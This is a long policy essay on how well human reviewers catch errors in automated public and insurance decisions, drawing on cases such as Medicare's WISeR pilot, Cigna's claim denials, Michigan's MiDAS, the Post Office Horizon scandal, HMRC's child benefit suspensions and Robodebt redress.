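Traditional Medicare has long required advance approval for only a few services. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year trial called WISeR, which requires advance approval for more than a dozen additional procedures, including steroid injections for back pain, in six states. Six technology companies review the requests and may use AI, but a human clinician must review every denial. The head of Humata Health, one of the six companies, told Bloomberg Government in *Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics* that its computers can approve a request but never deny one.

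CMS pays the companies a share of the money that Medicare saves. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), CMS says this does not reward denials, because the agency monitors them and can cut a company's payments or remove it from the programme. A company also loses its payment for a denial that the patient overturns on appeal. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued for the programme's records, says poor quality scores reduce a company's payments by only 5 to 10 per cent. CMS's actuary had warned that the companies had "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible", according to the advocacy article *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*.

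Losing the fee on appeal is a weak deterrent if few people appeal. In 2022, people appealed 6.4 per cent of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals. At those rates, a contractor would lose its fee on fewer than two denials in a hundred. WISeR covers different services, so its rates may be higher. But by June 2026 CMS had not released comprehensive data on the programme, according to the letter from Rep. DelBene's office.

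The records EFF obtained give a partial picture of the first three months. Two companies together denied more than 20,000 requests, and one of them, Virtix, which covers Washington state, denied more than it approved. In Texas, the contractor approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after human review, according to a *Washington Post* analysis that AASM, a sleep medicine association, quotes from EFF's complaint. If those figures describe the same requests, human reviewers approved more than half of those the first stage had not. The clinicians may have been correcting the software, or the software may have passed every doubtful case to them without making a recommendation.

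Some patients could not have appealed in time because they did not know what had been decided. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes letters in which CMS complained to four of the six contractors. In February 2026, 459 cases in New Jersey were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. The Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters, and providers in Washington complained of blank or incomplete ones. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start, and the Arizona contractor said the faults had not affected clinical review. Hanson notes that the letters do not establish whether anyone lost care they needed.

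Delay can do harm that a reversal won't undo, even though the case would count as a success in a table of appeal outcomes. Michael Edgerly, a veteran in Washington state who could not walk because of back pain, waited three weeks for a denial and another four for the approval that replaced it.

Doctors in the six states now provide fewer of these services. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) summarises a study by Neprash and Barnett, who compared these states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0 per cent and the other services by 19.5 per cent, relative to the earlier level. The data do not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary, as Neprash said. The data also include patients whose doctors never sent a request, and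 who therefore had no denial to appeal.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Requiring a clinician to review every denial doesn't set a minimum time for the review. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong (2023), in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims*, reported from internal documents that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers, denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Her signature was on the letter telling Nick van Terheyden, a physician, that his $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency had not been medically necessary, although the test had confirmed the deficiency.

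The software, called PxDx for "procedure-to-diagnosis", may not be AI. In its formal answer to a lawsuit over the denials, Cigna (2025) disputed that PxDx is even an "algorithm". The company also denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken the federal law on workplace benefit plans.

Patients filed that suit in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of it go ahead in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The judge allowed a claim that Cigna had breached its duties in running the plans, reasoning that the plan's wording called for more than a medical director who "pushes the button", as Courthouse News reported. He dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

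A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law. The ruling therefore did not establish how Cigna's doctors worked. By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and lawyers were still questioning witnesses, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). On 30 October the plaintiffs asked to represent a class of 3 million people, Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*. The trial is set for 30 November 2027.

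No court has yet decided whether the 1.2-second figure is accurate or whether the denials were wrong. These are separate questions, because a denial can be correct however little time it takes if the plan plainly excludes the test. But nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, and a doctor who doesn't read the file can't catch the software's mistakes.

### Reviewers who follow the software

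Even people with more time than Cigna's doctors often follow a faulty automated recommendation despite signs that it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose between job applicants for 16 occupations using a simulated AI. Participants who had no AI, or one without racial preferences, picked applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. The applicants were equally qualified, so accepting any single recommendation was not obviously a mistake. The bias was visible only across many choices, so a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice it.

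Experience helps reviewers catch wrong AI suggestions, but even experienced reviewers miss many. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists could see each scan while rating it. In the main set of 40 scans, 12 of the suggestions were wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80 per cent of scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20 per cent right and the most experienced 46 per cent.

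Training may not solve the problem either. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a course on using AI. Half of the doctors received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored about 73 per cent, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice contained no errors. The trial was small, and doctors can get more information from real patients than from written cases.

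Officials might also follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for this in the Netherlands, and also tested whether people follow algorithms more readily than human experts. In two experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert. In the larger experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whichever source it came from. The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and found neither effect. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

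This is good evidence that people don't find machines uniquely persuasive. It is less reassuring about human review, because people who defer to a wrong algorithm as much as to a wrong expert still fail to correct the error.

### Reviewers who catch the error

The best evidence that review can work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Child welfare hotline staff there decide which reports to investigate, and a statistical model shows them a risk score for the family. For a time, the software showed wrong scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) later compared the scores staff saw with the correct ones. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

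These workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they could form a view without the score. This probably explains much of the difference from Wilson's participants, who had little besides the AI's preference to separate equally qualified applicants. It can't explain everything, since Dratsch's radiologists had the scans. Independent evidence seems to help only reviewers who can interpret it and who look at it before they accept the software's answer.

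In Poland, job centres used a fixed scoring questionnaire, not machine learning, to sort unemployed people into categories, and clerks could change the result. *AI governance in the public sector* (Kuziemski and Misuraca, 2020) reports that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, for reasons that included lack of time, fear of trouble with supervisors and a belief that the process was objective. The clerks' fear is a better reason to doubt the review than the low rate of changes, which does not by itself prove that review failed because the scores might have been right.

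Even a little extra work can discourage people from disagreeing with an AI. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. Payment for accuracy had no consistent effect. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more of the errors. An official who must write a page of reasons to overrule the software, but nothing to agree with it, is in a similar position to the participants who had to make corrections.

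Reviewers also need the authority to change a decision when they find an error. EFF argues that a clinician's review in WISeR depends on having enough time and the power to override the AI, according to TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's consent for some overrides and still made them, so this authority does not have to be absolute. None of these studies varied time, evidence, authority and the burden of disagreeing together, and they do not show how much each contributes.

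### Oversight as a justification

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, thinks that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argues that promising a human check on every output makes a faulty system easier to adopt, because the promise answers critics without improving the system. When something goes wrong, the official who signed can then be blamed instead of the agency that bought the software or the company that built it.

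The Allegheny study is evidence against the stronger version of the first claim, since some reviewers do catch errors. A reviewer who catches half of the mistakes is better than none if the agency would have used the software anyway. But if the agency adopted the software only because a reviewer was supposed to make it safe, the people harmed by the mistakes the reviewer missed would have been better off with neither the software nor the reviewer.

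Green would still allow human oversight, but he would require an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that the system suits the decision and that the planned oversight works in practice. He would also open the agency's case to public scrutiny. An agency could gather part of the evidence by adding files with known errors to its reviewers' usual work and counting how many they catch. This would be cheap compared with an appeals system, and unlike an appeal, it doesn't depend on the person harmed noticing the mistake.

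## Why failures surface late and what records survive

An agency that never tests its own decisions depends on the people it has harmed to report its errors. Most of them don't appeal, and those who appeal know only their own cases. Years can pass before anyone sees a pattern, and by then the agency may have deleted the records it would need to find everyone else affected.

### Refusals that leave no outcome

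Suppose a lender uses software that accepts 600 of 1,000 loan applications. If 30 borrowers default, the lender learns that the software was wrong about them. If 100 of the people it refused would have repaid, the lender never finds out, because nobody lent them the money. Its reports show a 5 per cent default rate whether the software wrongly refused 100 people or none.

Managers at a lender hear about wrong approvals, which cost money, far more often than about wrong refusals. Retraining the model that screens applicants may not help, because the lender has repayment histories only for the people it accepted. A new model therefore learns little about the kinds of people the old one turned away and may go on refusing them.

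Fraud detection has a similar weakness if an agency treats failure to answer a letter as an admission. Someone who moved house and never received the letter then counts as a correctly identified fraudster, so undelivered letters make the system look more accurate.

### Michigan's MiDAS

Poor notice helped hide errors in the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which decided whether people qualified for unemployment benefit and whether they had committed fraud. It was rule-based software, not machine learning. Between October 2013 and August 2015 it flagged 53,633 cases as fraudulent, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017). The state agency, working with the US Department of Labor, later reviewed 22,427 of those cases and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93 per cent. When Michigan Public's *State review*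 (2016) reported that result in December 2016, the earliest fraud findings were more than three years old.

The error rate of the whole system was probably lower than the 93 per cent often quoted. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency said in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that it was reviewing about 28,000 more cases and had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had checked that year. If that rate held for all 28,000, and the two reviews covered different cases, about 34,000 of some 50,000 findings were wrong, or roughly two in three.

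An error rate of either size should have been obvious early on. But Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that in 2014 the agency failed to give many of the accused proper notice, so they could not appeal in time. It also reports that fraud findings were upheld in only 8 per cent of the appeals that people did make. As with the Medicare figures, we cannot infer from that percentage how many of the other findings were wrong, but it was a very good reason to review some of the files.

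Michigan's unemployment agency said in autumn 2015 that employees would start double-checking the system's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). By then, FOX 17 had spent months reporting on innocent people fined tens of thousands of dollars. The agency did not finish reviewing cases until August 2017, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

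### What the Post Office and Fujitsu knew

A postmaster whose Horizon accounts showed an unexplained shortfall might suspect the software, but could not see other branches' accounts, which the Post Office and Fujitsu could compare. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry found that postmasters began complaining that the system produced false figures almost as soon as it reached their branches, and that the complaints grew louder over the years.

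Some Fujitsu employees knew of the fault before the rollout. Sir Wyn Williams, the inquiry's chair, was satisfied that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, also knew or should have known about it. Many witnesses were very reluctant to accept this. The second version, which replaced the first in 2010, had bugs with the same effect, and he found that employees of both organisations knew about those too. These findings do not yet establish which individuals knew what, or when.

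In 2009, ten years after the rollout began, postmasters formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. By 2016 about 555 people were ready to sue together. A High Court judge accepted their main arguments in 2019, by which time a postmaster prosecuted in 2000 had waited 19 years.

People who could act probably recognised the fault much earlier, so only the first part of that time was a discovery lag. Better monitoring of the software would have shortened only that part. The rest of the delay came about because the organisation had good reason to resist the truth, since admitting one false shortfall would have cast doubt on every other shortfall it had collected and every conviction it had won.

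Horizon may not be the only British example. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* refers to revelations in August 2025 that courts service staff had covered up a software bug. The bug had made evidence disappear, or seem to, and had overwritten some of it.

### HMRC's child benefit suspensions

In 2025 HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, made thousands of wrong decisions about Child Benefit, which it also administers, and discovered them within about three months. Claimants must in most cases live in the UK, so HMRC asked the Home Office to match them with airline passenger data to find parents who had moved abroad without reporting it. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes what followed.

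Between August and October, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove they lived in the UK. It later confirmed that 59 per cent of them, about 14,000 people, were eligible, and found 38 per cent ineligible. A few cases were still open in April 2026.

The passenger data recorded people's travel plans, so someone who cancelled a trip at the last minute appeared to have left the country. Someone who flew out and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned, as did people from Northern Ireland who came back through the Republic and crossed the land border. Even an ordinary return flight could be missing from the data. The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK* reports that Simon Pilbrow lost his benefit over a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023, although he had flown both ways through Heathrow.

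HMRC had known that travel data could not prove where someone lived. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs of a current UK job, which removed 12 per cent of the matches before anybody lost a payment. HMRC had only temporary staff for the rollout and judged the check too complicated for them, so it moved the check to the end of the process, after it had suspended payments.

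Sources disagree about whether this system was automated. OECD's *HMRC AI System Wrongly Cuts Child Benefits for Thousands* (2025), an incident database entry, calls it "AI-driven" in an AI-written summary. HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, because staff opened each enquiry and suspended each payment. The auditors describe data matching and mention no machine learning. On either account, software selected the people whose payments staff then suspended.

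The errors came to light through phone calls. HMRC handled 132 calls about the scheme in the week of 15 September and 2,156 in the week of 13 October, by which time it realised it had to act. Newspapers and a parliamentary committee were also asking questions. At the end of October HMRC stopped opening new cases and brought back a simpler payroll check, which restored 5,327 payments by mid-November. It also let people confirm their eligibility by phone. By the end of December it had dealt with 93 per cent of the cases it confirmed as eligible.

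These errors were easier to spot than Horizon's because the money stopped at once and parents knew where they had been living, whereas a postmaster could not tell whether missing cash had ever existed. Thousands of people also received the same strange letter within a few weeks. The Detail's *HMRC U-turn after families wrongly stripped of Child Benefit* describes reports from hundreds of households in Northern Ireland, followed by others from across Britain.

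The final figures are less certain than they look. HMRC ended the benefit of anyone who did not reply, so the 38 per cent may include eligible people who never saw the letter or gave up on it. For travellers to most of Europe, the letter ran to 14 pages and contained more than 70 questions. The 59 per cent may also include ineligible people whose answers by phone satisfied HMRC. HMRC pointed out that compensation had stayed low, at £3,200 for 51 claimants by April 2026. That sum is poor evidence of how much harm the suspensions did, because claimants had to show a loss or distress to receive anything.

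### When the data or the world changes

Software that is accurate when an agency adopts it can also become less accurate later, which engineers call drift. Suppose a benefits agency trains a model on old claims in which people who often changed employer had often failed to declare income. If short contracts then become common, many honest claimants will look like the earlier dishonest ones. The agency can see from its input data that more claimants are changing jobs, but not that job changes have become a less reliable sign of undeclared income. To learn that, it must find out whether recent claims were truthful, including those of people who never answered its letters.

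Sometimes only the data feed changes. In HMRC's pilot, the Home Office looked for absences over the previous 12 months, but in the rollout it looked back five years, which nobody had planned. As a result, the system could flag parents for an absence that had ended before their child was born. HMRC noticed the change only after the rollout had begun, because the share of claimants that the Home Office matched had stayed about the same. Tracking that share alone would not have revealed the problem.

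### Finding errors sooner

The most direct remedy for missing outcomes is to check a random sample of refusals, as the US inspector general did with Medicare Advantage denials. If a share e of refusals is wrong, a random sample of n contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. Suppose an agency refuses 8,000 people a month and 400 of the refusals, or 5 per cent, are wrong. A sample of 60 from the first month's refusals has a 95 per cent chance of including an error. If only 1 per cent were wrong, the chance would be 45 per cent, and the agency would need to check about 300 files to raise it to 95 per cent.

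Even a tiny audit is enough to reveal errors as common as those in Michigan. At the error rate found in the first review, ten MiDAS findings picked at random in the autumn of 2013 would have included nine wrong ones on average.

This works only if the auditor can establish the truth, for example by calling the employer. An auditor cannot learn from any file whether a refused borrower would have repaid. A lender can find out by accepting a few randomly chosen applicants whom the software would refuse and treating any losses as the cost of the test. An agency deciding whether to leave a child with a violent parent cannot experiment this way.

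Complaints are easier to collect, but they help only if the agency counts them by the system that caused them. HMRC's total number of Child Benefit complaints did not rise during the suspensions. The scheme had affected about 24,000 claimants out of 6.9 million families, too few to show up in the total. Weekly calls about the scheme rose from 4 per cent of its open cases in mid-September to 13 per cent two weeks later.

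Starting slowly limits the damage from a hidden error if someone checks the early results. HMRC started slowly in 2025, with about 2,000 cases by mid-September, then sped up, opening 5,240 in one week of October. Its performance measures covered losses prevented and claims found ineligible, but did not directly track what eligible claimants went through. When it restarted in March 2026, it opened 50 cases a week, checked the quality of every one, made follow-up calls and gave people a month to reply before stopping any payments.

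Incident reports can warn other agencies planning something similar, but they are less likely to reveal a fault for the first time, because somebody has to notice it before filing a report. The OECD's entry on HMRC is dated 26 October 2025, more than a week after HMRC had seen the problem. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including breaches of fundamental rights law, but the deadline, generally 15 days, starts only when the developer becomes aware of the incident.

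Outside tests, like those Stewart proposes for applicants, can also reveal errors if they cover the version the deployer uses. A cross-government board backed HMRC's rollout based on the pilot, in which staff had checked payroll records first. HMRC had decided in May 2025 to drop that early check and did not tell the board, whose remit covered data sharing but not HMRC's own procedures. The board now asks agencies each year to declare such changes.

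### What it takes to reconstruct a decision

Three years may pass before an investigator opens the case of the man whose housing benefit stopped because of someone else's wages. By then, the tax office may have corrected its record, the agency may have replaced its software, and the official may have left. The current data and software could give the right answer and show no sign of the earlier error. The agency would need to have kept the following records.

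| Record | What it lets an investigator establish |
|---|---|
| The input data as they stood that day, and where each item came from | That the wages belonged to another man |
| The version of the software or model, and of any outside matching service | Which other people went through the same version |
| Settings and thresholds | Whether a mismatch of this size should have raised an alert |
| The original output | What the software actually recommended |
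| What the official saw and did, when, and why | Whether anybody examined the case before signing |
| The letter, and when and where the agency sent it | Whether the man had a fair chance to object |

Records also have to be searchable. Within months of the suspensions, HMRC could not tell the National Audit Office how many claimants had received the longer letter, because it could not easily extract the data. It also could not give an average time for restoring payments.

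Older systems may leave almost no records. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used accounting software called Capture, which ran from floppy disks. Lord Beamish, a campaigner for the postmasters, told the House of Lords on 10 March 2026 that the Post Office had no information about Capture when he first raised the matter (debate republished on the website Parallel Parliament). Campaigners and former users had to piece together how it worked. When the first Capture case went to the Court of Appeal, the person convicted had died, and the Post Office was opposing the appeal.

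### Models that have gone or give varying answers

An investigator who has the inputs can redo Robodebt's averaging with a calculator. Rerunning a learned model is much harder because it requires the numerical weights the model acquired in training, the code that prepared its data, and often the same supporting software. A deployer that rented the model over the internet cannot rerun it after the supplier withdraws it, unless the supplier agreed in advance to keep old versions available.

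A deployer that retrains its model every month will have used 30 versions in 30 months, and a fault may have existed in only four of them. Unless each log entry records the model version, nobody can tell which decisions came from those four.

Some models can also give different answers to identical inputs. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and even with that randomness switched off, small differences in how computers carry out the arithmetic can change the result. If an investigator reruns an old application 100 times and the model recommends refusal in 70 of those runs, this suggests that the original recommendation was unreliable, but only the stored output can show what the official saw. Asking the model to explain its old decision can't replace that record, because the model will write a new explanation that may have little to do with the original result.

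### Logs that reveal tampering

An institution that faces claims over its decisions may be tempted to alter its logs. Tamper-evident logging makes this detectable. Each time the system adds a record, it calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes unpredictably if anyone alters the data it was calculated from. The hash of each record also takes in the hash before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

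If someone later edits record 500, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any hash after it. An insider could recalculate the whole chain, so the institution has to regularly send the latest hash to an outside body, such as an auditor or a court. That body doesn't have to see any personal data, because the hash reveals nothing useful about the records.

Such a log cannot guarantee that the original entry was true. If a bug produced a false shortfall, the log would preserve it just as it would a real one. The log also cannot show events that the system never recorded.

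### The case for deleting records

A full record of the housing benefit decision would contain the man's income, address, family circumstances and perhaps his health. A thief could steal it, or the government could use it against him for a purpose nobody had in mind when the data was collected, as HMRC did when it treated old flight records as signs of emigration. The GDPR therefore requires organisations to collect no more personal data than necessary and to keep it no longer than they need it.

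Institutions can keep more evidence under these rules than they sometimes suggest. The GDPR's right to erasure has an exception for data needed to bring or defend a legal claim. An agency could move old decision records to a separate archive that only reviewers, auditors and courts may open, and keep records of adverse decisions longer than favourable ones. It could also give each person a copy of the record along with the decision. It can delete personal data and still keep a tamper-evident log if the log contains only hashes and the data is stored elsewhere.

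### How long the law requires records to last

The AI Act sets very different retention periods for the technical documentation and logs of high-risk systems. Under Article 18, developers must keep the documentation, which describes how the system works and how they built and tested it, for ten years after the system goes on the market or into service. Under Articles 19 and 26, developers and deployers must keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. The delay to December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems also applies to these duties.

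Colorado's new act will set a minimum of three years. Nobody yet knows how much detail companies will keep in practice.

Six months is short compared with the lags in the cases above. Suppose the agency that wrongly refuses 400 people a month carries out no audits and discovers the fault after 30 months, when it has made 12,000 wrong decisions. It could reconstruct only 2,400 of them from six months of logs, but all of them from three years of sufficiently detailed records.

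Under the six-month rule, the people who have waited longest lose their records. The agency would still have its ten-year technical documentation, so it might be able to prove that the fault existed but not identify the people it harmed. It probably has a list of everyone it refused, since payment files often last longer than logs. But it refused 192,000 people in the 24 months without logs, and the list doesn't show which 9,600 it refused wrongly.

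The agency will be able to reconstruct even fewer cases if it forgets to switch off automatic deletion. If it fixes the software on the day it discovers the fault but then spends three months deciding what to do, it will lose three more months of logs. It could have reconstructed 2,400 cases on the day of discovery, but the lost logs will leave it with only 1,200.

The Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, and a deployer that takes the words "appropriate to the intended purpose" seriously might keep them for years. But storage costs money and old logs mainly help people who want to sue, and the Act gives deployers little reason to keep them longer than the minimum. If the logs are gone before the limitation period ends, those people can still sue but may be unable to prove their case.

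### The presumption that computers work

In the criminal courts of England and Wales, missing records can hurt the defendant more than the institution that failed to keep them. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), the common law presumes that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. A defendant who disputes a computer's figures must therefore first point to some evidence that it went wrong.

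The law used to place this burden on whoever relied on the computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required them to show that the machine had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, consulted on replacing that test with a presumption. The Post Office, which brought its own prosecutions, was among the organisations that responded, according to Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, the year Horizon began to reach the branches.

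In the Horizon trials, prosecutors used the system's data to prove that money was missing, and argued that only theft, false accounting or fraud could explain the loss. The postmaster then had to find evidence of a fault in a system that the Post Office owned and Fujitsu ran. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, argued in February 2026 that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). Sir Wyn estimates that courts still acquitted about 7.5 per cent of those prosecuted.

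The presumption was also only part of the problem. It is rebuttable, and evidence to rebut it existed, but people who knew about the bugs did not reveal them. Section 69 might not have saved the postmasters if a Fujitsu employee had been willing to testify that Horizon was working properly, but the defence could at least have cross-examined that employee.

Attempts at reform have so far changed little. The ministry called for evidence in January 2025, and PROBabLE Futures (2025), a British research project on AI systems in criminal justice that produce probabilities, was among those who replied. The presumption fits such systems badly, because a face-matching program can work as its makers intended and still pick out the wrong person.

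In February 2026 Chakrabarti proposed bringing section 69 back, but withdrew the amendment after the minister hinted at another solution. In March she proposed a milder version that would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it or could reasonably do so, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the postmasters, told the Lords that France, Germany and India all set stricter conditions for computer evidence and that their criminal courts still functioned. Chakrabarti withdrew this amendment too, because the minister preferred to act through the rules of criminal procedure.

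The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, was cautious. In its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), members discussed the "potentially severe consequences" of having to prove in every case that a computer had worked. The objection is serious because nearly every prosecution now includes evidence from a phone, a till or a camera. It is weaker against Chakrabarti's second amendment, which required proof only when there was a real dispute.

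The committee approved a narrower draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. It concerned cases where hearsay and direct evidence come from the same system, such as an amount a clerk typed in and a total the software calculated. The next set of rules, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), came out on 29 June and did not amend the part on hearsay, and the presumption remained in place.

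Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, had asked in March how a person could show that a system had failed without proper access to it. A new hearsay rule would not solve that problem. Arbuthnot also wanted the government to deal with civil cases, which the criminal rules do not cover. Disputes about benefits, jobs and loans go to civil courts and tribunals, though some may never reach a judge.

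## Correcting thousands of wrong decisions at once

Many people harmed by a faulty system never appeal, and some who do can no longer prove their case. Mass correction can help both groups because it reverses a whole class of decisions without requiring each person to win an appeal.

The institution first has to decide which decisions belong to the class and find the people who received them. It then annuls the decisions and repays what it took. It may also owe compensation to people who lost a job or a home because of the error, and some of them will dispute the amount. It can usually calculate refunds from its own ledgers, but the ledgers don't show who sold a car to pay the debt, so compensation takes much longer than repayment.

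### Who belongs to the class

The affected decisions were easiest to identify in Robodebt, because the fault was a method and the department could look up where it had used that method. This was harder with Horizon, because in most cases nobody can now establish whether a bug caused a particular shortfall twenty years ago. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024 therefore defines who it covers by facts that are easier to check. In England and Wales, it covers people who worked in a branch that used Horizon, if the Post Office or the Crown Prosecution Service prosecuted them for theft, fraud, false accounting or a similar offence allegedly committed between 1996 and 2018.

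A boundary like this includes some people who did steal and excludes others who may be innocent. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The Act does not cover those cases, and in July 2026 critics were still complaining that the department was slow to review them.

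The Dutch government invited people to apply for redress over the childcare benefits scandal, and 69,000 had done so by the time applications closed at the end of 2023. The government has recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, a notice on its website. An open invitation can reach people whom the records miss, but officials then have to decide every application.

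Finding people can be difficult even with good records. In November 2025 Services Australia, the benefits agency, sent notices about new Robodebt compensation by post, email, text message or online inbox, according to its *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 of an estimated 450,000 affected people registered, Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*. The others may have moved, thought the money wasn't worth the trouble, or been tired of getting letters from the government.

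In Britain, 174 people had not answered letters from the Ministry of Justice, which was trying to determine whether the Act had quashed their convictions. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) quotes Neill Hudgell, a claimants' lawyer, as saying that trauma, fear and mistrust leave many people unable to deal with such letters. The problem extends beyond Horizon. The National Audit Office's *Government compensation schemes improve claims process but overall costs remain uncertain* found that every open scheme it examined, including those for infected blood and the Windrush scandal, had more to do to reach eligible people. This is a good reason to pay refunds automatically when the institution already knows whom it owes and how much.

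### Robodebt: refunds first, compensation later

The Australian government first agreed to repay more than A$720 million it had collected in debts and to drop a further A$400 million in demands, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. Compensation of A$112 million followed in 2022, an average of only A$280 for each of 400,000 people.

In June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million, after the royal commission uncovered evidence that the first settlement did not take into account. This averages A$3,800 for each of the 125,000 registered claimants. The total is fixed, so each person's share depends on how many others claim. If all 450,000 people affected had registered and qualified, the average would have been about A$1,060.

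Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. Gordon Legal, the law firm that led the class action and now administers the scheme, expects to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying on individual assessments in mid-2028. On top of the compensation, the government will pay up to A$60 million for administration, or about A$480 for each registered claimant. Because the awards are so small, two days of a lawyer's time on each file might cost more than the claimant received.

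Compensation can also reduce a person's benefits if the lump sum counts as income, and the agency that caused the harm would then take back part of the remedy. Australia's Department of Social Services promised to prevent this in *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026), a page on a website that tracks Australian legislation, records that a bill for this purpose passed in September. The Dutch government has arranged similar protection in the Netherlands but cannot require it in other countries. A Dutch government team supports about 1,700 affected parents who live abroad, and some of them could lose local benefits because of their compensation.

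### Quashing convictions by Act of Parliament

Repaying a postmaster's money does not remove the conviction. Normally only a court can do that, and from late 2020 the appeal courts quashed Horizon convictions case by case. By early 2024 they had cleared roughly 100 people. At about 30 a year, clearing another 600 would have taken 20 years, although the pace depended partly on how many people were willing to face a court again.

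The 2024 Act quashed every conviction that met its conditions on the day it took effect, without a hearing. The Ministry of Justice has since identified 611 of these convictions, according to The Justice Gap's summary of a report by the House of Commons business committee. Scotland passed a separate act.

Lawyers raised a constitutional objection to this method. In Britain, Parliament makes the law and the courts decide who has broken it. Someone who wants a conviction quashed normally has to persuade an appeal court that it is unsafe. Here Parliament quashed the convictions itself, without looking at the evidence in any individual case. A future majority could cite this as a precedent for clearing its own supporters. The Act also cleared some people who probably had stolen money, and nobody can say which ones.

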